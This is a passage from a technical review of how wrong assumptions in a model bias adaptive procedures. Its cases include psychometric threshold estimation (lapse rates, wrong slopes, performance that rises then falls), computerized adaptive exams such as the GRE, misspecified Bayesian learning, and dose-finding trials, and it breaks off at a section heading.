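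Prins reports in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that the bias was especially bad when an adaptive method had chosen the stimuli. Estimating the lapse rate afterwards could even make the bias worse than leaving the rate fixed at a wrong value.

The data may contain almost no information about lapses. *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, part of the documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, which fits psychometric functions, gives an example with 3,000 simulated trials, 600 at each of five stimulus strengths. The simulated observer has a threshold of 0 and never lapses, but answers only about 87% of trials correctly even at the strongest stimulus. The best fit puts the threshold at −0.29 and the lapse rate at 0.066. Curves with lapse rates of 0 and 0.1 fit almost equally well, because they are nearly identical over the tested range and separate only above it. After 3,000 trials, the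 posterior for the lapse rate is only slightly narrower than the prior.

The stimuli in that example were fixed in advance, so the problem can occur without adaptive selection. But the original psi method, which is adaptive, produces the same kind of data. It treats the lapse rate as known, so it doesn't place trials near the top of the curve to estimate it, and a later fit cannot recover the missing information.

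Prins proposed the psi-marginal method in 2013 to address this. It keeps a posterior that includes the lapse rate λ, but before scoring a candidate stimulus it averages λ out:

p(α, β | answers) = ∫ p(α, β, λ | answers) dλ

The method then picks the stimulus expected to leave the least uncertainty about the threshold α and slope β. A very easy trial gives little direct information about the threshold, but it can narrow the range of plausible lapse rates, and therefore of plausible thresholds. The method presents an easy stimulus only when that is expected to reduce uncertainty more than another trial near threshold would. Prins points out that targeting the lapse rate for its own sake would waste many trials.

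The experimenter can also average out the slope. In Prins's simulations, averaging out both the slope and the lapse rate changed where the method placed its stimuli, and made the threshold estimate more precise but the slope estimate less precise.

Easy trials reveal the lapse rate only if errors on them are lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* cautions that errors on the easiest stimuli can also come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli. For an observer with poor vision, even the strongest stimulus may be hard to see.

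Bak and Pillow included lapses in both the model that selects stimuli and the model that analyzes the answers. In their model, the observer ignores the stimulus on a fraction λ of trials and picks a response according to fixed probabilities, which may favor some responses. In their simulations, adaptive selection using a model without lapses lost its advantage over uniformly drawn stimuli when the observers lapsed.

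### Children who stop paying attention

Lapses are a particular concern in research with children, who often lose concentration. In *Psychophysics with children*, Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) asked 70 children aged 6 to 9 and 19 adults which of two patterns of dots was moving faster. Each participant completed a QUEST session, a staircase session and a session with constant stimuli. On trials that should have been easy, the 6- and 7-year-olds made more errors than the older children, who made more than the adults.

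Manning and colleagues simulated an observer modeled on one of the youngest children, with a true threshold of 0.97 degrees per second in speed difference, to see how such lapses affect threshold estimates. They ran 2,000 simulations of each procedure at each lapse rate from 0 to 0.4. They defined the lapse rate as the proportion of trials with a random response. Half of those responses are correct by chance, so a lapse rate of 0.4 produces errors on about 20% of easy trials. They ran QUEST with an assumed slope parameter of 3.5 and an assumed lapse rate of 0.02.

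The researchers estimated the threshold from each QUEST session in two ways: by taking the most probable value in QUEST's posterior, and by fitting a new curve to the same answers. With no lapses, QUEST's estimate was 0.19 degrees per second higher than the fitted one. At a lapse rate of 0.4, it was 2.57 higher, a gap more than twice the size of the true threshold. The two estimates also differed for the real participants, averaging 1.75 from QUEST's posterior and 0.93 from the fitted curves.

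Lapses can't explain all of this, since the simulated observer showed a gap even without them. In follow-up simulations, most of that gap came from the slope QUEST assumed. The new fit still beat QUEST's own estimate when Manning and colleagues fixed the lapse rate at zero, so estimating the lapse rate was not what made it more robust. The reason is probably that the new fit also estimates the slope, so a flatter curve can absorb some of the stray errors. This is compatible with the bias Prins found after refitting, because a new fit can be much better than QUEST's original estimate and still be wrong.

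Adaptive placement was not the main problem here either. When the lapse rate rose from 0 to 0.25, the fitted thresholds increased by 0.19 for QUEST and 0.18 for the staircase, compared with 0.26 for constant stimuli, the non-adaptive method. For comparison, the youngest children's thresholds were about 0.8 higher than the adults'. Manning and colleagues concluded that, if researchers fit a curve to the data, inattention could account for only part of the difference between children and adults.

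### Assuming the wrong slope

A wrong slope can bias the threshold even when observers lapse no more than the model expects. In *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020) simulated a version of ZEST with 30 trials per session and 2,000 sessions per condition. Assuming too steep a curve was generally worse than assuming too shallow a curve, although a far too shallow curve also caused bias.

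They then tested how well 260 people, from young children to adults, could see depth from small differences between the two eyes' images. They measured steepness by the spread, the range of stimulus strengths over which performance makes 95% of its rise. Spreads ranged from 0.03 to 3.5 on a scale where each unit is a tenfold change in strength, so no single value suits everyone. The researchers recommend assuming a spread between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the population, which makes the model slightly too shallow for most people.

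With that setting, ZEST generally had less bias and better precision than five methods that estimated the slope or averaged over it, including versions of psi and psi-marginal. A deliberately imperfect assumption can work better than a more flexible model, at least in short sessions, because each extra parameter takes trials to estimate. The result depends on knowing how slopes are distributed in the population, which a clinic that tests an unusual group of patients may not know.

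Errors in the shape of the S-curve seem to matter less for the threshold. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2005), in *Sampling Plans for Fitting the Psychometric Function*, fitted curves whose mathematical form differed from the one that generated the data, and found that every parameter estimate was wrong except the threshold.

### When performance rises and then falls

All the models so far assume that a stronger stimulus is never harder to detect. In depth perception this is often false. Disparity is the difference between the two eyes' images. A person needs some minimum disparity to see depth, but above an upper limit the impression of depth disappears. For some observers that limit is as low as 480 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Performance similarly rises and then falls in tests of pitch and motion. One study of pitch perception in people with cochlear implants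 discarded 15% of its data for this reason.

Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated what happens when the model omits the fall in performance. They compared six methods: constant stimuli, ZEST, psi, psi-marginal, and two variants called psi-grid and psi-marg-grid, which rescale the grid of candidate values during the session. Each method had one version with a curve that only rises and one with a curve that can also fall. Performance only rose for some simulated observers and rose then fell for others, while a third group had no depth perception and guessed on every trial. Sessions lasted 60, 90 or 120 trials, with 2,000 sessions for each of 13 thresholds between 5 and 1,960 arcseconds.

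| Simulated observer | Model with a rising curve | Model that allows a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Performance only rises | Median bias below 1% for adaptive methods, above 3.5% for constant stimuli | Median bias below 5% for all methods |
| Performance rises, then falls | Median bias above 4,000% for all methods | Median bias below 5% for all methods |
| Guesses on every trial | Up to 1.1% of sessions wrongly indicate depth perception | About 0.15% to 62.5% of sessions do so, depending on method and length |

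Chopin and colleagues calculated the 4,000% figure by expressing the median error as a percentage of the true threshold and averaging it over thresholds from 5 to 1,500 arcseconds. They treated any threshold above 1,300 as 1,300, the point at which they consider a person effectively blind to depth. A method that returned 1,300 every time would score about 4,400%, so the methods they tested scored close to the worst possible and typically classified people with good depth perception as having none. Doubling the number of trials made little difference.

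Their settings show how this can happen. Every adaptive method began with the same twelve stimuli, from 2,500 arcseconds down to 20. An observer with a threshold of 20 and a moderately steep fall would be guessing at 1,000 arcseconds and above, which covers the first five stimuli. Under the rising model, with a typical spread of 1, an error at 2,500 arcseconds is about 14 times as likely if the threshold is 2,500 as it is if the threshold is 20. A correct answer at 100 arcseconds favors the lower threshold only by a factor of two, since a person who sees nothing still guesses correctly half the time. Canceling one error on a strong stimulus therefore takes about four correct answers to weak ones.

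Constant stimuli failed as badly as the adaptive methods. That procedure tested nine strengths, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 3,000 arcseconds, whatever the observer answered. With the same strengths but a fitted curve that could fall, the bias dropped from above 4,000% to below 5%. Only the fitted curve had changed, so the wrong model was enough to cause the failure. Adaptive placement may still have made the bias worse, for instance by testing increasingly often at strengths where the observer was guessing. These simulations could not show whether it did, because every method already scored close to the worst possible.

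#### The cost of allowing for a fall

For observers whose performance only rose, using a model that allowed for a fall did not measurably worsen the estimates from psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid at 120 trials. With either version of the model, their bias was below 0.5% and the middle half of their estimates covered a range of about 15% of the true threshold. Allowing for a fall had a small drawback at 60 trials, when about 4% of sessions with a guessing observer produced a threshold that indicated depth perception, compared with none under the rising model. By 120 trials this fell to about 0.15%.

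Other methods did much worse. Psi and psi-grid missed at least 21% of guessing observers even at 120 trials, and constant stimuli missed more than half. This is probably because a curve that can fall allows errors on strong stimuli to be explained another way, which is that the observer may have a low threshold and a low upper limit. A few lucky guesses on weak stimuli are enough to make this plausible. Chopin and colleagues recommend psi-marginal or psi-marg-grid with the more flexible curve, even when nobody knows whether performance will fall.

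The results somewhat favor the flexible model, because the simulated observers' performance fell exactly as its formula describes. ZEST's ranking below psi-marginal should also be treated with caution, because ZEST assumed a spread of 2 while the simulated observers' spreads ranged evenly from 0.2 to 2. Following the advice of Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues would have given an assumed spread of about 1.3 to 1.6, although Chopin and colleagues tried a spread of 1 and found more bias.

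The same simulations suggest that a small error in the assumed lapse rate has little effect on the threshold estimate. The model assumed a rate of 1.75%, while the observers' true rates ranged from 0.5% to 3.5%. The adaptive methods still had a median bias below 1% when the assumed curve had the right shape.

### A slope bias that has nothing to do with a wrong model

Adaptive placement can bias the slope estimate even when every assumption is correct. The earlier result that the selection terms cancel out of Bayes' rule still holds, but it only covers what to conclude from the answers in one session. It doesn't prevent bias, which is the average error over many possible sessions.

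Suppose an observer reports whether each stimulus was visible, and detects a particular weak stimulus 30% of the time. After a miss, a staircase increases the strength toward the threshold and may not return to this level soon. After a detection, it decreases the strength further and will probably pass through this level again on its way up. In an extreme version, the experimenter tests this strength a second time only after a detection. The proportion detected is then 0 with probability 0.70, one half with probability 0.21, and 1 with probability 0.09, which averages to 19.5% rather than the true 30%.

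The reverse happens above the threshold, where a miss makes a second test more likely. A stimulus that the observer detects 70% of the time then appears to be detected 80.5% of the time. The estimated curve is too steep because the weak stimulus seems harder to detect than it is and the strong one seems easier. The threshold between them is largely unaffected.

Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, derived a general formula for this bias. If T is the number of trials at a given strength and π̂ is the observed proportion of correct answers there,

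bias(π̂) = −Cov(T, π̂) / E[T]

The covariance is zero when the experimenter fixes T in advance. In the example, a higher observed proportion goes with more trials, so the covariance is positive (0.1365). Dividing it by the average of 1.3 trials and changing the sign gives a bias of −0.105, the difference between 19.5% and 30%. Kristensen and colleagues show that adaptive designs keep the usual guarantees for very large samples. In small samples, the bias can offset some of the design's efficiency.

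Staircases make the estimated slope too steep because answers affect which trials come later, not because trials concentrate near the threshold. An experimenter could present every stimulus twice, let only the first answer guide the staircase, and analyze only the second. The trials would be just as concentrated, but the observed proportions would be unbiased because the second answers would not affect how often each strength came up. This would discard half the data. Without such a correction, the median slope in simulated staircases is still about 10% to 20% too steep after 100 trials, depending on the step size.

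Unmodeled lapses bias the slope estimate in the opposite direction, toward a flatter curve, and longer sessions don't remove that bias. In a session of ordinary length, the two errors can partly cancel, so a researcher may get a reasonable slope from a wrong model. The estimate may then get worse with more trials, because they remove the small-sample bias but not the effect of the lapses.

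## Does the estimate recover from misleading answers and settle on the truth?

In the 1990s the Educational Testing Service (ETS) began giving the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate school admissions test, as an adaptive computer test. Education Week (1999) quoted a critic at FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of tests, who accused ETS of rushing its computerized exams to market before they were ready. FairTest had helped one dissatisfied GRE taker get a refund. In 2000 the Chronicle of Higher Education reported that ETS itself had found flaws in how the exam rated some students. Chang and Ying (2008), in *To Weight or Not to Weight?*, cite widespread reports that some people scored much lower on adaptive exams than they would have on paper, and derive a cause from the mathematics of question selection.

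### Why a bad start lasts

If a strong examinee misses the first few questions because of nerves or an unfamiliar screen, the ability estimate drops. The usual rule then picks the questions that are most informative at this low estimate, and these tend to be easy and highly discriminating. Chang and Ying showed that such questions do little to move the estimate back toward the true ability unless the exam is long or its length can vary.

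Under the two-parameter model, an examinee has a 98.9% chance of correctly answering a question with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 3 units below their true ability. At that ability, the question provides 0.024 units of information, about 1/23 of the 0.56 units provided by a question with the same discrimination and matching difficulty. At the mistaken low estimate, however, the easy question looks like the best one available.

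The ability estimate is the value of θ that satisfies

Σ aᵢ · (Yᵢ − Pᵢ(θ)) = 0

where Yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer therefore pushes the estimate up by a(1 − P), and a wrong one pushes it down by aP. At the true ability, a correct answer to the easy question pushes up by only 0.016, while a wrong one pushes down by 1.48. It would take 90 correct answers to questions this easy to balance a single miss, so the estimate has to stay lower until the exam reaches harder questions.

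The estimate recovers in small steps. In an ideal exam, every question's difficulty matches the current estimate. Suppose an examinee in such an exam misses two questions and gets all the others right. Once the estimate is well above the missed questions, each further correct answer raises it by about 0.2 if the questions have discrimination 1.5, and by about 0.4 if they have discrimination 0.75. Climbing three units takes about fifteen correct answers in a row with the more discriminating questions and about seven with the others. Real examinees cannot sustain such a streak, because they miss more questions as the difficulty approaches their ability. One response is to save the highly discriminating questions for later in the exam. Chang and Ying also concluded that the scoring should give the opening answers less weight.

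The problem was known before the GRE went adaptive. Candell's *Application of Appropriateness Measurement to a Problem in Adaptive Testing* (1988) simulated exams of 15 to 25 questions in which the first one to five answers were random. Two random answers were enough to make the exam significantly underestimate ability. A statistical test designed for this pattern detected it with high accuracy, so an exam can at least flag some of the affected scores.

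### Strong students with bad luck and weak students with good luck

Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, simulated adaptive exams in which they marked the first two answers wrong, or right, regardless of the examinee's ability. The estimates for strong examinees who began with two misses were still considerably too low after 45 questions, while the estimates for weak examinees who began with two lucky guesses were much less biased.

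Part of the reason is that the three-parameter model, which the GRE used, allows for lucky guesses but not for careless errors. A ten-question example in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* shows the difference. The questions have difficulties from −4 to 4, and the reference examinee gets the five easiest right and the five hardest wrong.

| Answers | Two-parameter model | Three-parameter model (guess rate 0.2) | Four-parameter model (guess rate 0.2, ceiling 0.95) |
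|---|---|---|---|
| Five easiest right | 0.06 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| The same, but the hardest also right | 0.76 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| The same, but the easiest wrong | −0.76 | −1.64 | −0.19 |

Under the two-parameter model, the lucky guess and the careless error move the estimate about equally far. Under the three-parameter model, the guess raises it by 0.14 and the error lowers it by 1.42, about ten times as much. Adding a ceiling makes both effects small.

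A ceiling on the probability of a correct answer works like the allowance for lapses in perception experiments. With discrimination 1.5 again, missing a question 3 units below the true ability lowers the log-likelihood of that ability by 4.5, since the model gives the miss a probability of only 1 in 91. If the model allows for lapses on 4% of questions, the probability is about 1 in 20 and the log-likelihood falls by 3.0. The miss then lowers the estimate by 0.31 instead of 1.48. Rulison and Loken found that a four-parameter model combined with a less informative prior reduced the errors for strong students who started poorly, because the estimate climbed faster. A strong prior centered on average ability slows the climb by pulling the estimate back toward the average.

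#### Is it a bias at all?

*The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* recounts Green's 2011 objection that very proficient examinees rarely miss questions of middle difficulty, so looking only at those who did miss them guarantees finding a penalty. The objection is good if the model is right. An examinee with ability 2 would miss a question of difficulty 0 and then one of difficulty −0.5 only about once in 900 exams, again with discrimination 1.5, and most people who start that way really are weaker. But if the examinee is careless on 4% of questions, this start happens about once in 190 exams. The scoring then penalizes the examinee for an event that is about five times as common as the model assumes.

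The questions in the ten-question example were fixed in advance, so the scoring formula alone can produce the penalty. This also supports part of the objection. Adaptive selection adds to the penalty by replacing the hard questions, on which a strong examinee could make up the loss, with easy ones.

The average benefit of a ceiling appears to be small. Gören, Kara and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Aberrant Responses on Ability Estimation in Computer Adaptive Tests*, simulated 2,600 examinees with abilities from −3 to 3. After two forced misses, a 30-question exam underestimated ability by an average of 0.132 with the three-parameter model and 0.128 with a ceiling of 0.98. After one forced miss, it underestimated ability by 0.110 and 0.086. With no forced answers, the three-parameter model had a slightly smaller typical error, 0.358 against 0.369. These averages include weak examinees,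 who would probably have missed the questions anyway, so they understate the benefit for strong ones. *The four-parameter logistic item response theory model as a robust method* (2012) was more favorable, reporting that a ceiling made estimates more robust and reduced the number of questions needed to reach the required precision.

It is also unclear where to set the ceiling. In *Estimation of a four-parameter item response theory model* (2010), Loken and Rulison estimated ceilings from answers. Gören and colleagues report that these estimates ranged from 0.72 to 0.89, far below the usual 0.98. A ceiling can also make the ability estimate worse. In the ten-question example, when an examinee misses the third-easiest question instead of the easiest, the three-parameter model gives an estimate of −1.44, while the four-parameter model, which adds the ceiling, gives −1.82.

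A newer method, from Gao, Zhao and Wang's *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* (2026), keeps the same model but gives more weight to answers on questions close to the examinee's level. In simulations, this improved the estimates both for people who guessed or made slips and for people who answered normally. Gao, Zhao and Wang note that adaptive exams are especially vulnerable to slips because examinees cannot go back and revise an answer.

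Evidence from a live exam is more reassuring, but it covers only correct answers. *Guess Again* (2011), from GMAC, the council that owns the GMAT business school exam, used data from an operational testing program to simulate strings of correct answers at different positions. GMAC concluded that the special importance of the opening questions was a myth. Rulison and Loken also found little bias when the early answers were correct, and GMAC listed incorrect answers as a subject for future research. Misfit also does less harm when it is spread across the question pool, as DeMars (2022) found in *The (non)impact of misfitting items in computerized adaptive testing* with 30% of the questions misfitting.

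### Running out of time

Misleading answers can also come at the end of a test. Bridgeman and Cline (2004), in *Effects of Differentially Time-Consuming Tests on Computer-Adaptive Test Scores*, studied more than 100,000 GRE takers. About half would have had to guess on the last six questions of the analytical section to finish in time. Strong examinees had to guess even more, because the exam gave them harder questions, which usually took longer.

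In this case, the selection rule helps make the model wrong. The three-parameter model accounts for how difficult questions are but not for how long they take, and its guess rate describes someone who has tried the question and doesn't know the answer. For five-option questions that match the examinee's ability, the model predicts about 60% correct answers, while blind guessing gives 20%. An examinee who guesses blindly on six of these questions will get 1.2 right on average, instead of the predicted 3.6. Late answers move the estimate less than early ones, but no questions remain to correct the error.

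Bridgeman and Cline found that people who received unusually many time-consuming questions seemed to score lower than equally able people who received quicker ones. They warned that the comparison is complicated because time-consuming questions also tend to be hard and the exam measures more than one ability.

### What unlimited questioning can repair

If the model is right, a long enough exam normally overcomes a bad start. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, proved this for the Rasch model, in which every question has discrimination 1 and nobody guesses. If questions are available at every difficulty and each one is chosen to match the current estimate, the estimate converges to the true ability. For large n, its standard error after n questions is about 2/√n, or 0.2 after 100 questions.

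When discriminations vary, the proof requires them to stay between fixed limits, and a counterexample shows why. In it, the kth question has discrimination k³, and the examinee misses a long run of questions at the start. With positive probability, the examinee answers every later question correctly and the estimate still stays more than one unit too low forever. The later questions discriminate so sharply that they carry almost no information about an ability even slightly away from their difficulty, and each correct answer moves the estimate less than the one before. No exam contains such questions, but the respondent model in the example is correct, so even a correct model does not guarantee recovery if the questions become too narrowly targeted too soon.

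For a wrong model and a fixed mix of questions d, the posterior ends up at the best-fitting parameter θ*(d), a result that goes back to Robert Berk in 1966. An adaptive procedure has no fixed mix. The estimate determines which questions it asks, and the questions determine which estimate fits best. It can only come to rest at an estimate θ and a mix d that support each other:

- θ is the best-fitting parameter for the mix d;
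- d is the mix that the procedure asks when its estimate is θ.

Economists have studied the same condition in people who act on a wrong view of the world. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) defined the equilibrium as a state in which every action is the best one given the person's beliefs, and the beliefs are the best fit to the data those actions produce. They proved that if behavior settles, it settles on such a state, even though the beliefs can still be false.

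One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticizes a student after each performance. The performances are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so neither praise nor criticism has an effect. The instructor doesn't know about regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, and believes each performance equals the last one plus the effect of the feedback. If the instructor criticizes every below-average performance and praises every above-average one, performance rises by 0.8 on average after criticism and falls by 0.8 on average after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts to criticize mildly good performances too.

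The model includes a cost for such dishonesty. If the cost is twice the performance's distance from average, the process settles when the instructor criticizes every performance below 0.88, which is 81% of them. Performance then improves by 0.33 on average after criticism and worsens by 1.43 after praise. The instructor expects exactly these changes, so more data only confirm a belief in an effect that doesn't exist.

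### Lock-in and endless switching

The same thing can happen in an exam. Suppose the model allows only two abilities, −1.1 (weak) and 1.1 (strong), and the exam has an easy question of difficulty −1.1 and a hard one of difficulty 1.1. Both questions can be repeated in equivalent versions. With discrimination 1, the model predicts a 50% chance of a correct answer when ability matches difficulty, 90% when a strong examinee gets the easy question, and 10% when a weak examinee gets the hard one. The exam always gives the question whose difficulty matches the more probable ability.

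The real examinee has ability 0, halfway between the two. Easy questions support "strong" if the examinee gets more than about 73% of them right, and hard questions support it if the examinee gets more than about 27% right. The long-run outcome depends on how steeply the examinee's true success rate changes with difficulty.

| True slope | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Easy question supports | Hard question supports | Long-run result |
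|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 37% | weak | strong | Settles on one ability, by chance |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | strong | weak | Never settles |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | strong | weak | Never settles |

With a slope of 0.5, whichever ability the exam currently favors leads it to ask questions whose answers tend to support that ability. Each easy question multiplies the odds of "weak" by about 1.24 on average, and each hard question does the same for "strong". A few early answers can therefore determine which ability the exam settles on, and the probability it gives to that wrong conclusion then keeps growing. With a slope of 2, the examinee performs on easy questions exactly as the model predicts for a strong person and on hard questions exactly as it predicts for a weak one. The estimate keeps switching between the two however long the exam continues, although it may often give one of them a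 high probability.

The outcome depends on the selection rule as well as the examinee. A rule that maximizes expected information gain would do the reverse in this example. When the estimated probability that the examinee is weak is close to 1, this rule selects the hard question, because a strong examinee's answers to it would differ most clearly from the prediction. The estimate would then lock in for the examinee with a slope of 2 and switch forever for the one with a slope of 0.5.

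In 1991, Yaw Nyarko described a model in which a monopolist switches between prices endlessly. The monopolist learns about demand from sales, but none of the demand curves it considers is right. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) explains that the switching occurs because the beliefs that best fit the data from each action make another action optimal. The same paper finds that cycles can occur even with a correct model, for exceptional values of the true parameters. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), in some of Nyarko's examples the share of time spent on each action settles even though the actions never do.

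Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out when each outcome occurs for a learner with two candidate models and two actions. Their learner uses Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. If the models recommend different actions, there are three possibilities:

- Data from each action support the model that recommends it. The learner ends up certain of one model, and chance decides which.
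- Data from both actions support the same model. The learner ends up certain of that one.
- Data from each action count against the model that recommends it. The probabilities fluctuate forever.

Dai and colleagues report that the same classification holds for other rules that act on the posterior. They also find that with many candidate models, the learner is more likely to discard most of them than to keep fluctuating among all of them. Their learner is designed to earn rewards rather than gain information, so the result applies to questioning only by analogy. But in both cases, the problem arises because the current estimate determines what data come next.

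### How a wrong slope can still lead to the right place

The two-ability example exaggerates the danger because it leaves out every ability in between. If the estimate can take any value, the same effect that caused the endless switching can make it settle on the true value.

Suppose the model is logistic with a fixed slope, possibly a wrong one, and the procedure always asks the question on which it predicts a success rate of p. The fitting equation is the one given above. Since the slope is the same for every question, it cancels, which leaves

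Σ Yᵢ = Σ Pᵢ(θ)

The fitted model must predict exactly as many successes as the person has had. If the estimate settles, almost all the questions end up close to a single difficulty, where the model predicts a success rate of p, so the observed success rate must also approach p. The procedure has therefore found the difficulty at which the person really succeeds with probability p, regardless of the slope.

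For p = 0.5, one can also see why the estimate settles. When all the questions are fairly close to the estimate, the equation gives

θₙ₊₁ ≈ θₙ + (4/a) · (Y − ½) / (n + 1)

where θₙ is the estimate after n answers, Y is the next answer and a is the assumed slope. If the questions are too easy, the person succeeds more than half the time, and the estimate rises on average. If they are too hard, it falls. A wrong slope changes the size of the steps but not their direction.

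This is a version of Robbins and Monro's 1951 method, which takes smaller and smaller steps to find where an unknown rising curve crosses a given level. The method doesn't need a model of the curve. According to Chang and Ying, C. F. Jeff Wu discovered the connection in 1985. In simulations, Wu found that fitting a logistic curve was more efficient than the original method for moderate-sized samples.

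A wrong slope still affects how fast the estimate recovers. In the long run, an early error shrinks in proportion to n^(−r), where r is the true slope divided by the assumed one.

| Assumed slope | To halve an early error, multiply the number of answers by | Long-run variance compared with the right slope |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true slope | 1.4 | 1.33 times as large |
| Equal to the true slope | 2 | the same |
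| Twice the true slope | 4 | shrinks more slowly than 1/n |
| Four times the true slope | 16 | shrinks more slowly than 1/n |

Assuming too shallow a slope makes the estimate noisier, but assuming too steep a slope can leave it close to a bad start for a very long time. This agrees with Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues' advice to assume a slope slightly shallower than most people's. It also explains how a wrong slope can bias a 30-trial session even though the bias would eventually disappear.

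The guarantee covers only the point that the procedure targets. Suppose it targets 75% correct, the true slope is 1 and the assumed slope is 2. The procedure will find the true 75% point, which is 1.10 units from the true 50% point. But with the assumed slope, that distance is 0.55, so anyone who reads the 50% point off the fitted curve will be wrong by 0.55 units, however many answers they collect.

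#### Dose-finding and the conditions

Medical researchers rely on the same argument. In early cancer trials, doctors look for the dose that causes serious side effects in a chosen share of patients, such as a quarter. One method refits a curve with a single unknown parameter after each patient, then gives the next patient the dose whose predicted risk is closest to that share. Shen and O'Quigley proved in 1996 that this method can settle on the right dose even when the curve has the wrong shape.

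Their proof needs a strong condition because a trial has only a handful of doses. For every dose, a curve fitted to the true risk at that dose alone must recommend the target dose. The examinee with a slope of 0.5 in the two-ability exam violates this kind of condition, because answers to the easy question alone lead the method to choose the easy question again. Using a finer set of doses or questions doesn't guarantee that the condition holds.

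The argument also assumes that the procedure keeps aiming at the same success rate. If it moves among several parts of the curve, as a procedure that also estimates the slope may do, the fit balances errors at different places, and the result again depends on the mix of queries. The argument also requires the fitting equation to have a single solution. Chang and Ying point out that with a guessing parameter it can have several, and they replaced it with an approximation that has only one.

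The respondent must also stay the same. After n answers, each new answer has a weight of about 1/n, so the estimate adjusts slowly to a change that comes after many questions. If a person's ability shifts slightly after 100 answers, the estimate moves only about halfway to the new level over the next 100, even with the right slope.

Finally, the true success rate must cross the target only once, and in the direction the model assumes. In depth perception, this condition fails for the observers whose performance rises and then falls as the stimulus gets stronger. In a two-choice task with a target of 75%, their success rate crosses the target twice. Just below the upper crossing point, they succeed more than 75% of the time, so the procedure weakens the stimulus and moves toward the true threshold. Just above it, they succeed less than 75% of the time, so the procedure strengthens the stimulus,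 which makes the task even harder.

The observer only guesses when the stimulus is far above the upper crossing. The resulting 50% success rate keeps pushing the estimate upward until it reaches the strongest available stimulus. Every trial in that range supports the same wrong conclusion, which may be why longer sessions barely helped in the simulations by Chopin and colleagues.

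## Why does the procedure report too much certainty?

An adaptive procedure reports the uncertainty of its estimate, usually as a standard error or the width of the posterior. People use this figure to decide how far to trust the result and when to stop asking questions, but it comes almost entirely from the model. In the two-parameter exam model, each question adds a² · P · (1 − P) to the total information. This expression does not contain the answer, and answers affect it only by changing the ability estimate used to calculate P. Forty well-matched questions therefore give about the same standard error whether the examinee thought about them or pressed keys at random.

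### A person who answers at random

Type L answers "yes" to question A with probability 0.1, and type H with probability 0.9. Suppose the real person instead decides each answer by tossing a coin. This is plausible, since Gao and colleagues list random guessing among the aberrant responses that cause problems in adaptive exams. Neither type describes this person, and both are equally far from the true probability of 0.5.

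As before, the procedure keeps asking A. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of H by nine and each "no" divides them by nine, which gives

odds of H = 9^(number of "yes" − number of "no")

After 25 answers, the split is 13 to 12 in 31% of runs, which gives odds of 9 to 1 for one type or the other. In the remaining 69%, the two counts differ by at least three, and the procedure gives odds of at least 729 to 1 in favor of a false hypothesis. Asking more questions raises this share, to 84% after 101 answers, because the typical difference between the counts grows with the square root of the number of answers.

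A split of 15 "yes" to 10 "no" gives odds of 59,049 to 1 for H, although a real H would say "no" that often in only about one session in 13,000. An L would produce this record far more rarely still. Bayes' rule compares the two types only with each other, so the posterior does not reflect how poorly both fit the answers.

Asking question B some of the time would make the false certainty grow more slowly. An L says "yes" to B with probability 0.5, and an H does so with probability 0.7.

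| Questions asked (25 answers) | Runs that end with odds of at least 729 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Only A | 69% |
| A and B in turn, starting with A | 43% |
| Only B | 2% |

An answer to B multiplies the odds of H by only 1.4 or 0.6, so a lucky streak shifts the odds less. Asking B would not solve the problem, though, because L happens to give the right probability for B. The answers would slowly favor L, and the odds would typically pass 729 to 1 after about 75 of them. But the procedure doesn't ask B. It chooses A because the model's most confident predictions are about A, and confident predictions that are wrong produce false certainty fastest.

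### The reported spread and the real one

With a continuous trait, one can compare the width of the posterior with the spread of the estimates that would result from repeating the whole session many times. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that under fairly general conditions a wrong model's posterior approaches a normal curve around the best-fitting parameter, and that this curve generally has the wrong width. For a single trait and n answers,

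reported variance ≈ 1 / (n · V)

actual variance ≈ J / (n · V²)

V measures how sharply the average fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. J is the variance of the push that a single answer gives to the estimate. In the two-parameter model, that push is a(Y − P). When the model is right, J equals V, so the two variances are equal. Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich formula because, with several traits, J becomes a matrix between two copies of the inverse of V.

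Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 2, an interval that holds 95% of the posterior probability will contain the true average in only 67% of studies. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, the interval will almost always contain the true average. A wrong model can therefore also report too little certainty, as happened when Sloman and colleagues deliberately set the model's noise ten times too high. Too much certainty is the more common danger, because the things modelers leave out, such as lapses and changes of mood, mostly add variation.

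Correcting the width of an uncertainty interval does not move its center. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted only to ratings from the two ends of the range, the prediction at the midpoint is 0.25 too high. With a noise standard deviation of 1, its standard error is 1/√n, so the prediction is off by 1.2 standard errors after 24 answers, 3.9 after 240 and 12 after 2,400. The sandwich formula gives the same standard errors here because the model describes the answers at the two ends perfectly.

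#### How selection widens the gap

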